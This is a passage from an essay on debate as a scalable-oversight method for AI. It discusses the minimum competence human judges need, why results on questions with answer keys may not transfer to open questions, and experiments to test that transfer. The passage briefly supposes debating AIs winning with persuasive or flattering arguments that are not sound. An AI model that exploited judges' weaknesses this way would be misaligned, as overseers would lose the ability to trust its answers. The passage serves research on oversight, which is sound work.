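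On this view, the required competence depends on how much harm the remaining errors could do, and it might be far above the level at which debate starts to help. In the first invented table, judges at level 3 gain six points from debate but still approve 40% of wrong solutions. Buhl and colleagues don't know how low systematic error would need to be, and they expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

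### Questions without an answer key

Developers most want oversight for questions whose answers nobody knows, but a minimum measured on questions with known answers may not apply there. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving wants experiments to verify the assumed limit on people's error rate. Wei Dai objects that no experiment can verify this limit for questions with no source of ground truth.

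The best reason to trust results from easier tasks is that debate is meant to reduce hard questions to ones the judge can easily answer. In the debate about primes, the judge checks one number regardless of whether the range contains 16 numbers or a trillion. If debates about hard questions end in the same kinds of steps as debates about easy ones, researchers can directly measure how well people judge those steps.

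Failure on easy tasks is also informative. Gould and colleagues start with tasks that have checkable answers because, if debate training doesn't help there, it "almost certainly won't on fuzzy ones". A judge too weak to evaluate arguments about grade-school mathematics is unlikely to be able to evaluate arguments about research strategy.

Success is less informative. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one. Some true answers may also be hard to defend in words. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an AI that has to predict the next word in a document. It may identify the most likely word from patterns it can't explain. If another word is easier to argue for, debate would reward the wrong choice. Buhl and colleagues raise a similar concern about good taste in research, which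 matters for the system in their safety case.

There is also a selection effect, because answer keys cover only questions whose answers somebody could work out or verify. Flaws in answers to those questions are therefore of a kind that people can recognise, but the flaws that matter most in the work of more capable AI may not be.

Researchers could test whether the minimum for easier questions helps predict the minimum for harder ones by grouping questions with known answers by difficulty. They would locate the minimum on the easiest group, predict it for the next, and check the prediction. Several correct predictions in a row would make it more reasonable to extrapolate to questions without known answers, especially if the groups also covered different subjects. Repeated wrong predictions would show that judging skill doesn't transfer reliably even among questions with known answers.

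Some partial checks remain past that point. Irving and Askell mention an experiment in which employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés with white-sounding and African American-sounding names. Nobody knows whether a particular applicant deserves an interview, but most people agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name. Researchers could therefore hold debates about both versions of a résumé and compare the judges' verdicts. Different verdicts would reveal bias even without an answer key, though a judge who treated both versions alike could still be wrong about both.
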